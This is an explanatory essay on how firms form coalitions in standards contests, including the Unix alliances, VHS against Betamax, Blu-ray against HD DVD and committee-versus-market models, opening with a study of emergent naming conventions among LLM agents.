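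*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar test on groups of AI agents run by large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. Each group contained copies of one of four models from 2023 and 2024. Two agents at a time chose between the names Q and M, earning 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt described its last few interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a larger group.

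Groups that started with no history settled on M more often than Q, whichever model the agents used. With two of the models, the groups settled on M in all 40 runs. Yet single agents with no memory chose the two names about equally often. The preference developed as the agents interacted, because they responded differently to the two names. A Llama 3.1 agent's first choice was close to even, but by its third interaction it chose M about 56 percent of the time.

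The researchers then started groups with everyone using the same name and added agents committed to the other one. The number needed to overturn the convention varied a great deal:

| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
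| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. The models aren't perfectly comparable, since the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory and only three runs per test. But even within a single model, a slight tendency among the adopters, too small to see in their first choices, made the difference between a convention that fell by itself and one that survived until 42 percent of the group opposed it. A tipping point measured for one pair of options is therefore a poor guide to the tipping point for another.

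Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced a known result. They also argued that agreement was trivial, because an agent tends to repeat a name that has just worked. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that if every agent stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. When they asked the models about the prompt, every answer described a two-player game. They also argued that a model reproducing the expected outcome should have kept an established convention, but committed minorities overturned it.

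That seems a good answer for the results on minorities, although the researchers admit it is hard to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model has already learned. Either way, the experiment only tested how these models behave in a naming game, so it can't be used to estimate what share of an industry would be needed to replace a standard.

### Commitments and endorsements

The confederates and the committed agents persisted regardless of the consequences for them, but real allies need a reason to persist. A firm's commitment is credible when the firm would lose by reversing it or can't reverse it. An endorsement, such as a press release or a name on a consortium's member list, is easy to give and withdraw, and a firm can endorse two rival standards at once.

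This difference matters to a willing firm in the bandwagon example, which goes first only if it puts the chance of being followed above two-thirds. Suppose the firm initially puts that chance at one-half. Of the firms that would follow, 80 percent endorse the new standard, but so do 60 percent of the firms that wouldn't. An endorsement raises the chance to only 57 percent, so the willing firm doesn't switch. Now suppose that firms must pay a deposit to endorse the standard and lose it if they don't switch. If only 10 percent of the firms that wouldn't follow still endorse, while 80 percent of those that would follow still do, an endorsement raises the chance to 89 percent and the willing firm switches.

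Non-binding endorsements can still work when everyone wants to adopt the same standard and only needs to know which one. They can also influence people who have little other information, as the false download counts did in Salganik and Watts's music market. They are most likely to fail when the endorser could gain by abandoning the standard.

Sunk investment, money that a firm has spent and can't get back, gives the firm a stronger reason to stay. Most of the Erie Railroad's prospective allies could go back on their promises cheaply because they had made them before building their lines. But even an ally that has invested will leave if the gain from switching exceeds the cost. The Ohio and Mississippi built to the Erie's gauge, then left it once better connections were worth the cost of converting.

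Contracts can bind firms that haven't invested yet by making them pay if they leave. These contracts fail if the penalty is smaller than what a rival offers, or if they expire before the contest is over. A contract can also be written to take effect only once enough other firms have signed, which removes the risk of going first. But if the required number is too high, many firms may sign without any of them ever having to switch.

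Adopters may doubt the sponsor as well as each other. In the pricing example, A's sponsor raised its price as soon as it had ten users. Buyers who expected to need more equipment later could foresee the increase and stay away. The sponsor can reassure them by licensing other manufacturers to make the product on terms fixed in advance, so that competition keeps later prices down. But lower prices reduce the later profits that would have paid for the early discounts. And if the licence covers only the current version, the sponsor can still charge more for the next one.

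## How firms choose which coalition to join

In the examples so far, a firm always benefits when others adopt its standard, but some of those adopters may be its competitors. If two workstation makers share a standard, customers can switch between them without replacing any software, so the two must compete harder on price. A firm choosing a coalition therefore cares about who the other members are as well as how many there are. *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (Axelrod, Mitchell, Thomas and colleagues, 1995) models this choice and tests the model on nine computer companies.

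### A four-firm example

Suppose four firms divide themselves between two alliances, each with its own standard. A and B are close rivals of size 4. C and D are small firms of size 1 that compete with nobody. A firm's payoff is the total size of its allies, except that a close rival's size is subtracted instead of added. In an alliance with C and D, A gets 1 + 1 = 2. If B joins them, A gets 1 + 1 − 4 = −2.

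A division is stable if no firm could do better by moving to the other alliance while everyone else stays put. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The table covers every division except three, which are the same as ones shown but with A and B or C and D swapped.

| Division | A firm that gains by moving | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | A, from −2 to 0 | No |
| {A, B} against {C, D} | A, from −4 to 2 | No |
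| {A, B, C} against {D} | A, from −3 to 1 | No |
| {A, C} against {B, D} | C, from 4 to 5 | No |
| {A, C, D} against {B} | None | Yes |

The only stable divisions are {A, C, D} against {B} and {B, C, D} against {A}. A and B are identical, so their qualities can't determine which division forms, but the order of recruitment can. The rival that signs the first small firm also gets the second. If A signs C first, D would get 4 + 1 = 5 with A and C but only 4 with B, so D also joins A.

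This works only because the rivals are evenly matched. If B had a size of 6, D would get 6 from joining B and 5 from joining A and C, so D would choose B, and C would follow as soon as it could.

The definition of stability also considers only moves by one firm at a time. C and D get 5 each with A, and they would get the same with B if they moved together. B would gain 2 if they joined, so it could win both over with a small payment, unless A matched the offer. *Alliance Formation in Standard Setting* (Coenen and Gröndahl, 2006) applies a stricter test called the core, which also requires that no group of firms could do better by leaving together.

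### The general formula

Axelrod and colleagues give the utility that firm *i* gets from belonging to alliance *L* as:

*U*<sub>i</sub>(*L*) = Σ<sub>j∈L</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub> − [α Σ<sub>j∈L′</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub> + (α + β) Σ<sub>j∈L″</sub> *s*<sub>j</sub>]

Here *s*<sub>j</sub> is the size of firm *j*, *L*′ is the set of firm *i*'s distant rivals in the alliance, and *L*″ is the set of its close rivals. Every ally adds its size to firm *i*'s utility, but a distant rival also subtracts α times its size, and a close rival subtracts α + β times its size. The four-firm example sets α to 0 and β to 2, so each close rival causes a net reduction in utility equal to its size.

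At least one division is always stable, provided that rivalry is mutual. Each division can be scored by multiplying the sizes of each pair of allies, making the product negative if the two are close rivals, and adding up the products. In the example, the score is 9 for either stable division, 8 for {A, C} against {B, D}, and 1 for all four together. Whenever a firm moves to an alliance it prefers, the score rises by the firm's gain times its size. The score can't rise forever, so the moves must eventually stop. They can stop at more than one division, so the model may predict several possible outcomes without determining which will occur.

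### The Unix alliances of 1988

AT&T owned the operating system Unix, but many computer makers sold their own versions of it. In early 1988 AT&T agreed with Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, to combine AT&T's version with features that Sun already used. Other makers feared that AT&T and Sun would always have the newest Unix technology first, and they objected to tighter restrictions in AT&T's licences, according to *Economic Issues in Computer Interface Standardization* (Saloner, 1988), a paper partly funded by one of the resulting alliances.

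In May, seven companies, including IBM, DEC, Hewlett-Packard (HP) and Apollo, announced the Open Software Foundation (OSF), which would develop a common system starting from IBM's version of Unix. Each sponsor committed $4.5 million a year for three years and got a seat on the board. Ordinary members paid $25,000 a year. In October, companies that supported AT&T, including Sun, Prime and Fujitsu, formed a rival group that became Unix International.

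Axelrod and colleagues tried to predict which alliance each of nine companies would join. They measured a company's size by its share of the technical workstation market, except for AT&T, where they used expert estimates. They classified companies as close or distant rivals by how far each specialised in Unix workstations. With α and β both equal to 1, and no more than two alliances allowed, the model had two equally good stable divisions:

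| | One alliance | The other alliance |
|---|---|---|
| First prediction | DEC, HP, Sun | Apollo, AT&T, IBM, Intergraph, Prime, Silicon Graphics |
| Second prediction | AT&T, IBM, Prime, Sun | Apollo, DEC, HP, Intergraph, Silicon Graphics |
| What happened | AT&T, Prime, Sun (Unix International) | Apollo, DEC, HP, IBM, Intergraph, Silicon Graphics (OSF) |

The second prediction placed eight of the nine companies correctly, all except IBM. The first placed five correctly, which is the worst possible score, because any division of nine companies into two unnamed groups must match the real one for at least five of them. There are 256 such divisions, and ten place eight or more companies correctly, so two random guesses would do as well as the model about 8 percent of the time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one contest and could be luck.

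The two predictions stayed the same for any α between 0.8 and 1.5 and any β between 0.7 and 1.5. But when α is 1, a distant rival adds as much to an alliance's value for a company as it takes away. The company then gains nothing from a larger alliance and chooses the one where its close rivals have the smaller combined size. The test is therefore stronger evidence that companies avoid their rivals than that they seek large alliances.

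In *Optimizing Conflicts in the Formation of Strategic Alliances* (2000), the physicists Florian and Galam objected to the limit of two alliances. When they removed it and kept α and β at 1, they found 150 stable divisions, with an average of 6.57 alliances each. They then tried lower values of α. If α + β was below 1, all nine companies formed a single alliance. Slightly higher values of β produced 14 divisions into two alliances. Florian and Galam ranked these by how many values of α and β, and how many starting points, led to each one. The real division came ninth.

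Axelrod and colleagues justified the limit of two alliances by arguing that standardisation is worth less when there are more standards. Florian and Galam replied that the formula already rewards larger alliances, so a small number of alliances should be a result of the model, not an assumption. They seem right that the model can't explain why there were two. But by late 1988 a computer company had two Unix alliances to choose from, so the limit is reasonable if the question is only which one it would join. Florian and Galam's top-ranked division, which put AT&T, IBM and Sun against the rest, also places seven of the nine companies correctly.

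### Why the alliances formed, and what became of them

The companies' complaints fit the idea that rivalry drove their choices. DEC and HP, for example, said that AT&T seemed to be trying to outflank them. They apparently joined the OSF to stop AT&T and Sun from controlling Unix, not because they expected it to win. This is some evidence against the view that allies merely join whichever option would have won anyway. An early coalition can also backfire, as when the agreement between AT&T and Sun provoked their rivals into forming one of their own.

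The formula leaves out that the OSF started from IBM's own version of Unix, which helps explain IBM's choice. IBM had a technology to promote as well as rivals to avoid. Saloner also argues that IBM and DEC would probably have preferred no common standard, because each had many customers locked in to its proprietary systems. But staying out became riskier once other companies and large customers were moving towards a standard. The US Air Force, for example, had already won permission to require a standard software system in a $3.5 billion contract, over DEC's objections.

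AT&T and the OSF discussed combining their efforts in 1988. By joining, AT&T would probably have ensured the OSF's success, but it would have given up its chance to license an operating system that every computer maker needed. The large OSF sponsors stood to benefit if the effort became confused, since their customers would then stay with their existing systems. So they had little to lose by insisting on terms that AT&T would refuse. Computer users would have gained a great deal from a single standard, but they had no part in the negotiations.

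Neither of the two Unix alliances, the Open Software Foundation (OSF) and Unix International, defeated the other. By 1993 Microsoft was moving into workstations and corporate data centres, where Unix had been strong, and the main members of both alliances agreed to work on common specifications. Unix International merged into the OSF in 1994. In 1996 the OSF merged with X/Open, a standards group founded by European computer makers, to form The Open Group, which still certifies systems that carry the UNIX name.

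The model could not have predicted the merger. It has no customers, prices or outside competitors, and it treats the two alliances' technologies as equally good. It predicts who allies with whom, not which standard wins. One could explain the merger afterwards by supposing that competition from Microsoft made the Unix companies care less about their rivalry with one another, but it is easy to find parameter values that fit a known outcome. In the four-firm example, if a close rival subtracted only a quarter of its size, A would get 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 in an alliance of all four and nothing by leaving, so that alliance would be stable.

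### Why full unity is often unstable

With the original payoffs, the four firms' total payoff is highest when they all join one alliance. C and D then get 9 each and A and B get −2 each, for a total of 14, compared with 12 in either stable division. The single alliance is unstable because A and B each gain 2 by leaving, and neither bears the loss this causes to C and D.

C and D could pay the rivals, A and B, to stay in a single coalition. Compared with {A, C, D} against {B}, a single coalition would leave A 4 worse off and B 2 worse off, but C and D each 4 better off. If C and D each paid 3, they could fully compensate A and B and still be 1 better off each. But C and D would each like the other to pay, and A and B have reason to demand more than their losses. In practice, standard setters can compensate a firm by including its patents in a common standard, as they did for US Robotics in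 the modem standard. Sponsors can also pay firms to join one side, as they did in the contests over video formats.

Van Wegberg shows that a single coalition can be unattractive even when no firm minds sharing a standard with a rival. In his model, two of four firms are sponsors with their own technologies, and the other two just want a common standard. If all four adopt the same technology, each earns *c*, and the technology's sponsor earns an additional *a*, for example from patents. The firms can negotiate in a grand coalition, which includes everyone and decides by consensus, or split into two committees, each with one sponsor and one other firm.

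In the grand coalition, the sponsors choose between the technologies in each round until they agree. In the competing committees, each pair decides in each round whether to adopt its sponsor's technology or wait. If one committee adopts first, the other follows. If both adopt in the same round, there are two incompatible standards, and each sponsor earns *a* but nobody earns *c*.

Suppose *a* and *c* are both 1 and firms value a payoff in the next round at half as much as one now. Van Wegberg's equations then give these results:

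| | Grand coalition | Competing committees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decision in any round | 39% | 85% |
| Chance that the outcome is a single standard | 100% | 55% |
| Expected payoff for each sponsor | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| Expected payoff for each other firm | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The grand coalition is slow because each sponsor holds out for its own technology. Competing committees decide sooner and let sponsors earn *a* even if the standards are incompatible. The other two firms do better in the grand coalition because they earn nothing without a common standard. In van Wegberg's simulations, sponsors prefer the grand coalition when *a* is at most half of *c*, and competing committees when *a* is at least 0.7 of *c*. AT&T, which hoped to license Unix to the whole industry, probably had a large *a*.

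The grand coalition may decide sooner than two competing committees when *a* is tiny and firms are very patient, because each competing committee hesitates for fear of adopting at the same moment as the other.

Even without sponsors, firms may prefer to leave someone out. Economides and Skrzypacz (2003), in *Standards Coalitions Formation and Market Structure in Network Industries*, consider identical firms that form coalitions one after another. A firm proposes a coalition, which forms if everyone invited accepts, and the remaining firms then form theirs. A firm's profit depends on two things: its own coalition's share of all the firms, and how concentrated the industry is in a few coalitions. If *w* is the weight on the first, profit rises with:

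*w* × (own coalition's share) − (1 − *w*) × (concentration)

The measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the coalitions' shares, so it equals 1 when every firm uses the same standard. A high *w* means that network effects are strong compared with the extra competition that a common standard brings. With 13 firms, the coalitions change as follows:

| Weight on own coalition's share (*w*) | Sizes of the coalitions |
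|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | Every firm on its own |
| 0.13 to 0.24 | Six pairs and one firm on its own |
| 0.28 to 0.32 | 5, 4, 3 and 1 |
| 0.43 to 0.48 | 9 and 4 |
| 0.55 to 0.61 | 11 and 2 |
| 0.61 to 0.65 | 12 and 1 |
| Above 0.65 | All 13 together |

Full unity therefore requires strong network effects. For *N* firms, *w* must be at least 2(*N* − 1) / (*N* + 2(*N* − 1)), which rises towards two-thirds as *N* grows.

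Economides and Skrzypacz describe the single firm in the second-last row as defecting, but their formula suggests that the others shut it out. Take *w* = 0.62. If all 13 firms form one coalition, each scores 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. If twelve form a coalition without the last one, their share falls to 12/13, but concentration falls further, to about 0.86, and each scores about 0.246. The firm left out scores about −0.28, so it would much rather join. It can't easily get in by agreeing to take a small share of the profits, because once invited, it could reject the others' offer and propose its own coalition.

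The coalitions are also usually unequal in size. When exactly two form, the smaller always has fewer members than half the larger plus one, so a group of eight might face a group of four but never a group of five. But because the firms in this model are identical, the model can't predict which ones will join the larger coalition.

The twelve firms can exclude the thirteenth only if they control who may use their standard. If they publish it and let anyone adopt it, the thirteenth will adopt it too, because joining raises its score from −0.28 to 0.24.

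## How recruiting allies decided two video format contests

A coalition that controls its standard can keep rivals out, but a sponsor that starts behind may need as many allies as possible. In the mid-1970s two Japanese companies were preparing videocassette recorders (VCRs) cheap enough for home use. Sony had Betamax, and the much smaller Victor Company of Japan (JVC) had VHS. Neither machine could play the other's cassettes. Sony started selling its machine about a year and a half earlier, yet by 1988 Betamax made up only 0.3 percent of the two formats' combined output. Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, attribute this outcome mainly to how the two companies recruited allies.

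### Sony's offer in 1974

Sony had cooperated with its rivals before. In 1970 it signed a patent-sharing agreement with JVC and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, the world's largest seller of colour televisions. All three supported Sony's U-Matic as the standard recorder for schools and other institutions. The U-Matic was a compromise, because Sony had seemed ready to make a smaller machine but its partners couldn't yet mass-produce one. Sony's engineers came to feel that the company had missed an early start in the home market by waiting for its partners.

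In September 1974 Sony proposed that Matsushita and JVC adopt Betamax, and it showed a prototype to RCA, a leading American television maker. By then Sony had started tooling up its factory, so changing the design would be expensive. The other companies could accept or reject the machine but had little chance to influence its design.

RCA turned Betamax down because its cassettes lasted only one hour. Earlier that year RCA had placed 200 of its own recorders with American customers and concluded that a successful machine needed at least two hours. It gave up its own design after seeing how far ahead Sony was, but decided to wait for something better. Matsushita raised the same objection in December, though pride may also have influenced its response. According to NYU Stern's *Betamax and VHS* (2002), a teaching case, Konosuke Matsushita was unhappy that Sony hadn't consulted him about the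 design. JVC was already designing VHS to record for two hours, and the reactions from RCA and Matsushita made it more determined to continue.

Sony went ahead alone. It launched Betamax in Japan in the spring of 1975, at 229,800 yen (about $800), and in the United States in February 1976. In July 1975 Hitachi asked for a licence, and Sony refused, saying that the machine wasn't yet perfected. Cusumano and colleagues think Sony was still hoping for Matsushita, which had factories that could make VCRs. Hitachi would have needed Sony to build its first machines for it, and Sony had never let other companies put their names on its products. "Sony is not an OEM manufacturer," its chairman Akio Morita declared early in 1976. (An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, builds products that another firm sells under its own brand.)

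### What JVC offered

JVC told Matsushita about VHS in April 1975 and then began showing a prototype to other companies. Hitachi, which Sony had turned down five months earlier, became JVC's first ally in December and helped recruit Sharp and Mitsubishi, which had agreed to join by the autumn of 1976. JVC started preparing its own factory only in May 1976, after Hitachi had joined.

That summer both sponsors asked Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry for support. The ministry leaned towards Sony, which already had a product on sale, and suggested that JVC adopt Betamax or negotiate a common standard, but no agreement followed. JVC put VHS on sale in Japan in October 1976, and Matsushita publicly adopted it in January 1977, giving up its own incompatible recorder.

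JVC made its allies several concessions that Sony had refused. It built machines for Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi to sell as their own, although it could produce only 2,000 to 3,000 a month and Hitachi's order alone took a large part of that. It helped licensees with manufacturing and marketing. It also let them take part in developing the format, and Matsushita's technical advice sped up work on the first machine. JVC's managers asked prospective partners to support "the best system we are all working on", which made the partners feel they had a stake in it. JVC's design was also simpler than Betamax, with fewer parts and assembly steps, so licensees worried less about whether they could make it.

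JVC made its hardest concession in 1977, when it let its ally Matsushita change the format. JVC had tried to interest RCA late in 1976, but RCA turned it down because JVC couldn't build enough machines. Matsushita could, and in February RCA asked it for a recorder that could record a whole football game, which meant at least three hours. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers to the problem and within two months had doubled the recording time to four hours by narrowing the tracks and slowing the tape. By the end of March it had agreed to supply RCA with about 50,000 of these machines that year. JVC's staff thought the change would spoil the picture and refused to work on it.

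By the end of 1977 the two camps looked like this:

| | Betamax | VHS |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese companies | Sony, Toshiba, Sanyo, Pioneer, Aiwa, NEC | JVC, Matsushita, Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi |
| American companies | Zenith, Sears | RCA, GE, Magnavox, Sylvania, Curtis Mathes |
| Camp's share of Japanese colour TV sales, 1976 | 37% | nearly 60% |
| Camp's share of US colour TV sales, 1976 | 41% | 49% |

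In Europe, Philips and its German ally Grundig had a third format, but their machines were outdated. JVC signed up Thorn, Thomson, Telefunken and Nordmende, and by 1978 almost every European brand outside the Philips camp had chosen VHS.

### When VHS took the lead

Cusumano and colleagues give annual production for both formats:

| Year | Betamax (thousands) | VHS (thousands) | VHS share |
|---|---|---|---|
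| 1975 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 39% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 44% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 60% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 61% |
| 1980 | 1,489 | 2,922 | 66% |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 68% |
| 1982 | 3,717 | 9,417 | 72% |
| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 75% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 80% |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 92% |
| 1988 | 148 | 44,761 | 99.7% |

The VHS figure for 1976 is probably too high, because about three-quarters of the machines it includes are listed as Matsushita's, and Matsushita was still making its own format then. So Betamax's early lead was, if anything, larger than the table shows.

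At the end of 1977, Betamax still had the larger installed base, with 619,000 machines built against at most 449,000 for VHS. A year later, VHS was ahead. Early buyers had favoured Betamax, but the early allies who favoured VHS controlled most of the brands and shops that would reach later buyers, an influence that Arthur's model of increasing returns leaves out. Those later buyers far outnumbered the early ones. The 619,000 Betamax machines built by the end of 1977 were about a quarter of one percent of the 240 million recorders that the two camps had built by the end of 1988.

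### Which advantage mattered, and when

Recording time mattered most at the start. RCA and Matsushita turned Betamax down in 1974 because its recording time was too short, and when VHS went on sale in October 1976, it recorded for two hours to Betamax's one. Sony caught up five months later, but Matsushita moved to four hours during 1977, and Sony didn't pass that until March 1979, with a machine that recorded for four and a half. VHS had a clear advantage in the period when it took the lead. Cusumano and colleagues treat this as one of several temporary differences, since Sony kept losing ground after it had caught up. But a temporary advantage can have a lasting effect if it comes when a market is about to tip, so recording time may still have been important. Picture quality can't explain why VHS won, because its picture was no better than Betamax's and may have been slightly worse.

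Price explains less of the outcome. In Japan, Sony's two-hour machines of March 1977 cost 255,000 and 258,000 yen, while JVC's first VHS machine cost 256,000 and Matsushita's first cost 266,000. Prices diverged in the United States, where RCA undercut Sony in August 1977. Zenith, which was paying Sony $100 more per machine than RCA paid Matsushita, demanded new terms. Sony and Zenith took more than two months to match RCA's prices.

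By 1978 the VHS camp could build 126,000 machines a month, 100,000 of them at Matsushita, while the Betamax camp could build 65,000. Cusumano and colleagues argue that much of VHS's advantage came from being able to deliver more machines. Their own figures make this doubtful for 1978, because over the year as a whole VHS makers used only about 58 percent of their capacity and Betamax makers about 76 percent. Matsushita's factories may have mattered more in early 1977, when they allowed it to promise RCA 50,000 machines. They may also have mattered because long production runs kept its costs down.

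Prerecorded films came too late to put VHS ahead. In the late 1970s, three-quarters of American VCR owners bought no prerecorded tapes. As late as 1983, 40 percent of owners never used them and only 8 percent called them important. But RCA was already promoting films in 1978, when it gave away two cassettes with each recorder, supplied by Magnetic Video, the first company to sell feature films on tape. By 1980, VHS accounted for an estimated 70 to 90 percent of American cassette dealers' revenue. Tape sales and rentals then doubled every year from 1982 to 1986, and shops stocked the format that most of their customers owned. Betamax's output grew until 1984, even as its market share fell, then dropped by almost half in 1985. Films probably explain why Betamax didn't survive as a second format, as Cusumano and colleagues also conclude.

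The number of allies alone is a poor explanation for VHS's win. NYU Stern counts 40 firms in the VHS camp by 1984 and only a dozen in the Betamax camp, but many of the 40 joined after VHS was winning. Among the world's ten largest television makers, the VHS companies sold 26.6 percent of all colour sets in 1976, and the Betamax companies sold 25.8 percent. VHS's advantage came from smaller brands, some of which followed RCA. GE, Sylvania, Magnavox and Curtis Mathes joined in 1977 because they thought whatever RCA sold would probably become the American standard.

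Matsushita's contribution is easier to see. In 1978 it made 36 percent of all the machines in the two formats, more than Sony's 28 percent. Without its output, the other VHS makers would have had 24 percent to Betamax's 40. This is a rough calculation, since other companies would have filled some of the gap, but no other ally made nearly as much difference. Matsushita also supplied the long recording time and the low American prices, so these advantages came partly from recruiting it.

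Being owned by Matsushita must have helped JVC win its parent's support for VHS, but it didn't guarantee the result. Sony evidently didn't think the matter was settled, since it tried again to win Matsushita over in March 1976. Matsushita also spent at least 14 months studying how to manufacture VHS before committing itself. Morita later regretted his own approach, saying, "We didn't put enough effort into making a family."

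### Could Sony have recovered?

By 1981 VHS was outselling Betamax two to one worldwide. If a market that has tipped cannot tip back, nothing Sony did after that should have mattered. Sangin Park's *Quantitative Analysis of Network Externalities in Competing Technologies* (2004) tested this idea with American data from 1981 to 1988. In Park's model, buyers choose between recorders that have network effects, and a small number of manufacturers set prices. Once such a model fits actual sales, an economist can change one factor, such as how hard Sony promoted Betamax in a given year, and calculate what would have happened.

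Park found that VHS's larger network explained at least 70 to 87 percent of its sales advantage, depending on the year. He measured this advantage as the logarithm of the ratio of VHS to Betamax sales. For example, if VHS outsold Betamax four to one and the network accounted for three-quarters of the logarithm, removing the network advantage would reduce VHS's lead to about 1.4 to one. In the early 1980s, most of the network advantage came from buyers' expectation that VHS would grow faster, and less from the number of machines already in use.

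Sony fought back in the United States with sales pushes in 1983 and 1987, but each interrupted VHS's progress only briefly. In Park's simulations in *Strategic maneuvering and standardization in the presence of network externalities* (2003), Sony could have reversed the tipping if it had started to push in 1983 as hard as it did in 1987, when the same effort was too late. In a 2004 version, *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, Park concludes that there was no irreversible critical mass, meaning no number of users after which VHS was certain to win. The trailing sponsor needed an advantage large enough to outweigh both the gap in installed base and buyers' expectations, and the size required could change over time.

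On this evidence, an early lead makes recovery more expensive but not impossible, so an early coalition could matter a great deal without determining the result. The evidence doesn't establish whether a bigger push would have been worth the money to Sony. Nor can the data explain how VHS got ahead, because they start three years after it overtook Betamax. Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, used earlier data and found that Betamax would probably have dominated the American market in 1985 if Sony had introduced its recorders aggressively at the beginning. By that estimate, Sony could have made up for its weaker coalition by selling more machines itself. But it would have needed to get them into shops, and several of the large American brands were selling VHS.

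These estimates depend heavily on the models behind them. *Measuring Network Effects in a Dynamic Environment*, which Park later wrote with two other economists, describes several problems with this kind of work. Buyers can put off a purchase because they expect lower prices and more films next year. Researchers may also have sales figures for hundreds of machines but only one figure each month for the number of films available. If sales and the number of films rise together, it is hard to tell whether the films raised sales or something else that changed over the same months did.

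### Blu-ray and HD DVD

Sony had a chance to apply these lessons in the 2000s, when it promoted Blu-ray for high-definition films and Toshiba, its old Betamax ally, promoted the rival HD DVD. M'Chirgui, Chanel and Calcei (2010), in *Why are some coalitions more successful than others in setting standards?*, date the contest from 2004 to February 2008 and describe the two sponsors' strategies as almost identical. Both tried to sign up partners of every kind. This time Sony had Matsushita on its side, along with Philips, Pioneer, Samsung and Sharp. Toshiba had NEC, Microsoft and Intel.

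The film studios were the most important complementors. Disney, Fox, Lionsgate and Sony's own studio released high-definition films only on Blu-ray, and Universal released them only on HD DVD. Paramount and Warner supported both at first. In August 2007 Paramount dropped Blu-ray, which left Warner as the only major studio still selling both.

Toshiba released its first HD DVD players in the spring of 2006, a few months before the first Blu-ray players, and generally sold them for less. Sony responded with the PlayStation 3, a games console launched in November 2006 with a Blu-ray drive in every unit. Microsoft sold an HD DVD drive for its Xbox 360 console only as an optional extra. Millions of people therefore acquired a Blu-ray player because they wanted to play games. Many of them may never have bought a film, but studios could see a large group of households that needed only the disc.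 The console let Sony build an installed base without waiting for film buyers to choose a format, but the drive added an expensive component to a machine that Sony was already selling at a loss.

On 4 January 2008, Warner announced that it would release films only on Blu-ray from the end of May. Major retailers, including Walmart and Best Buy, then turned against HD DVD. On 19 February, Toshiba said it would stop making HD DVD players.

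Warner's decision badly damaged HD DVD, even though it added no films to the Blu-ray catalogue. A complementor that supports both sides can do a great deal of damage to either by leaving. Suppose that of ten popular films, four are only on Blu-ray, three are only on HD DVD, and three come from a studio that supports both. A Blu-ray owner can watch seven of the ten, and an HD DVD owner can watch six. If the studio that supports both drops HD DVD, the Blu-ray owner can still watch seven, but the HD DVD owner can watch only three.

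When Warner defected to Blu-ray, it was probably joining a side that was already ahead. Of the 261 companies in the data of M'Chirgui and colleagues, 125 supported only Blu-ray, 70 supported only HD DVD and 66 supported both. Blu-ray discs had also outsold HD DVD discs in the United States during 2007, and Paramount's defection to HD DVD five months before Warner's announcement had not saved the format. Warner's announcement turned HD DVD's gradual decline into a sudden one. The contest might have lasted much longer if Warner had chosen HD DVD instead.

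M'Chirgui and colleagues also found that a coalition was more likely to win if its members were similar to one another. Their data covered 261 companies, but all of them took part in the same contest, so any difference between the winning and losing camps will look like a cause of victory, even if it had no effect.

### Timing, concessions and uncommitted allies

The film and electronics industries had avoided a similar contest in 1995. Sony and Philips were promoting one design for a film disc, and Toshiba, Matsushita and Time Warner were promoting another. IBM and other computer companies wanted a single disc for both films and data, and they refused to support either design until the sponsors agreed on one. That autumn the sponsors accepted a compromise, the DVD, which combined most of Toshiba's disc structure with a data-encoding method from Sony and Philips.

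Nobody had yet sold a player in either format, so neither camp had customers to abandon. By contrast, Sony had been selling Betamax for more than a year when the Japanese ministry tried to arrange a similar compromise in 1976. The computer companies could also threaten to withhold a large new market from both sides, while the ministry apparently had no comparable leverage. Starting negotiations early does not guarantee agreement, however. Sony and Toshiba discussed a common high-definition disc in 2005, before either company's format had gone on sale, but the talks failed.

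In all these contests, the most influential companies were those that could still choose either side and controlled something the sponsors couldn't easily replace. Matsushita had factories, RCA had American customers and Warner had films. Toshiba and Sanyo were large companies, but they were worth less to Sony in 1977. Together they could make only 20,000 recorders a month in 1978, and they couldn't replace RCA's position in the United States.

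Sponsors could make concessions most easily before they had committed to a design. JVC could let Matsushita suggest changes in 1975 because it hadn't yet equipped a factory, whereas Sony would have had to replace equipment it had already bought. NYU Stern reports that sharing VHS so openly kept JVC from earning much on its investment. Still, JVC made roughly five million machines in 1984, about 17 percent of all Betamax and VHS machines made that year. Sony, which had kept much tighter control of its format, made 9 percent.

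## Agreement in committees against adoption of working technology

The sponsors of the DVD agreed on one design before anyone had sold a player. VHS and Betamax instead competed in the shops until Betamax had almost disappeared. Farrell and Saloner compared these two ways of choosing a compatibility standard in *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988). They found that a committee is slower than the market but more likely to produce a single standard, and that firms do better with the committee even when delay is costly. Firms do better still in a mixed system, where they can negotiate but also act alone.

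### Committees, markets and a mixture

Suppose two firms each own a technology. If both adopt the same one, its owner earns 4 and the other firm earns 3. If each adopts its own, they earn 1 each. Every round of delay reduces these payoffs by 10 percent.

In the market, each firm can permanently adopt its own technology or wait. If only one adopts, the other follows, but if both adopt at once, their technologies are incompatible. In a committee, each firm can insist on its own technology or give way. If exactly one gives way, they agree; otherwise they meet again in the next round. Farrell and Simcoe liken the market to a game in which two people grab for a dollar, and the committee to a war of attrition, where each side hopes the other will give up first. In the mixed system, the committee meets at the start of each round, and if it fails to agree, either firm may adopt its own technology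 before the next meeting.

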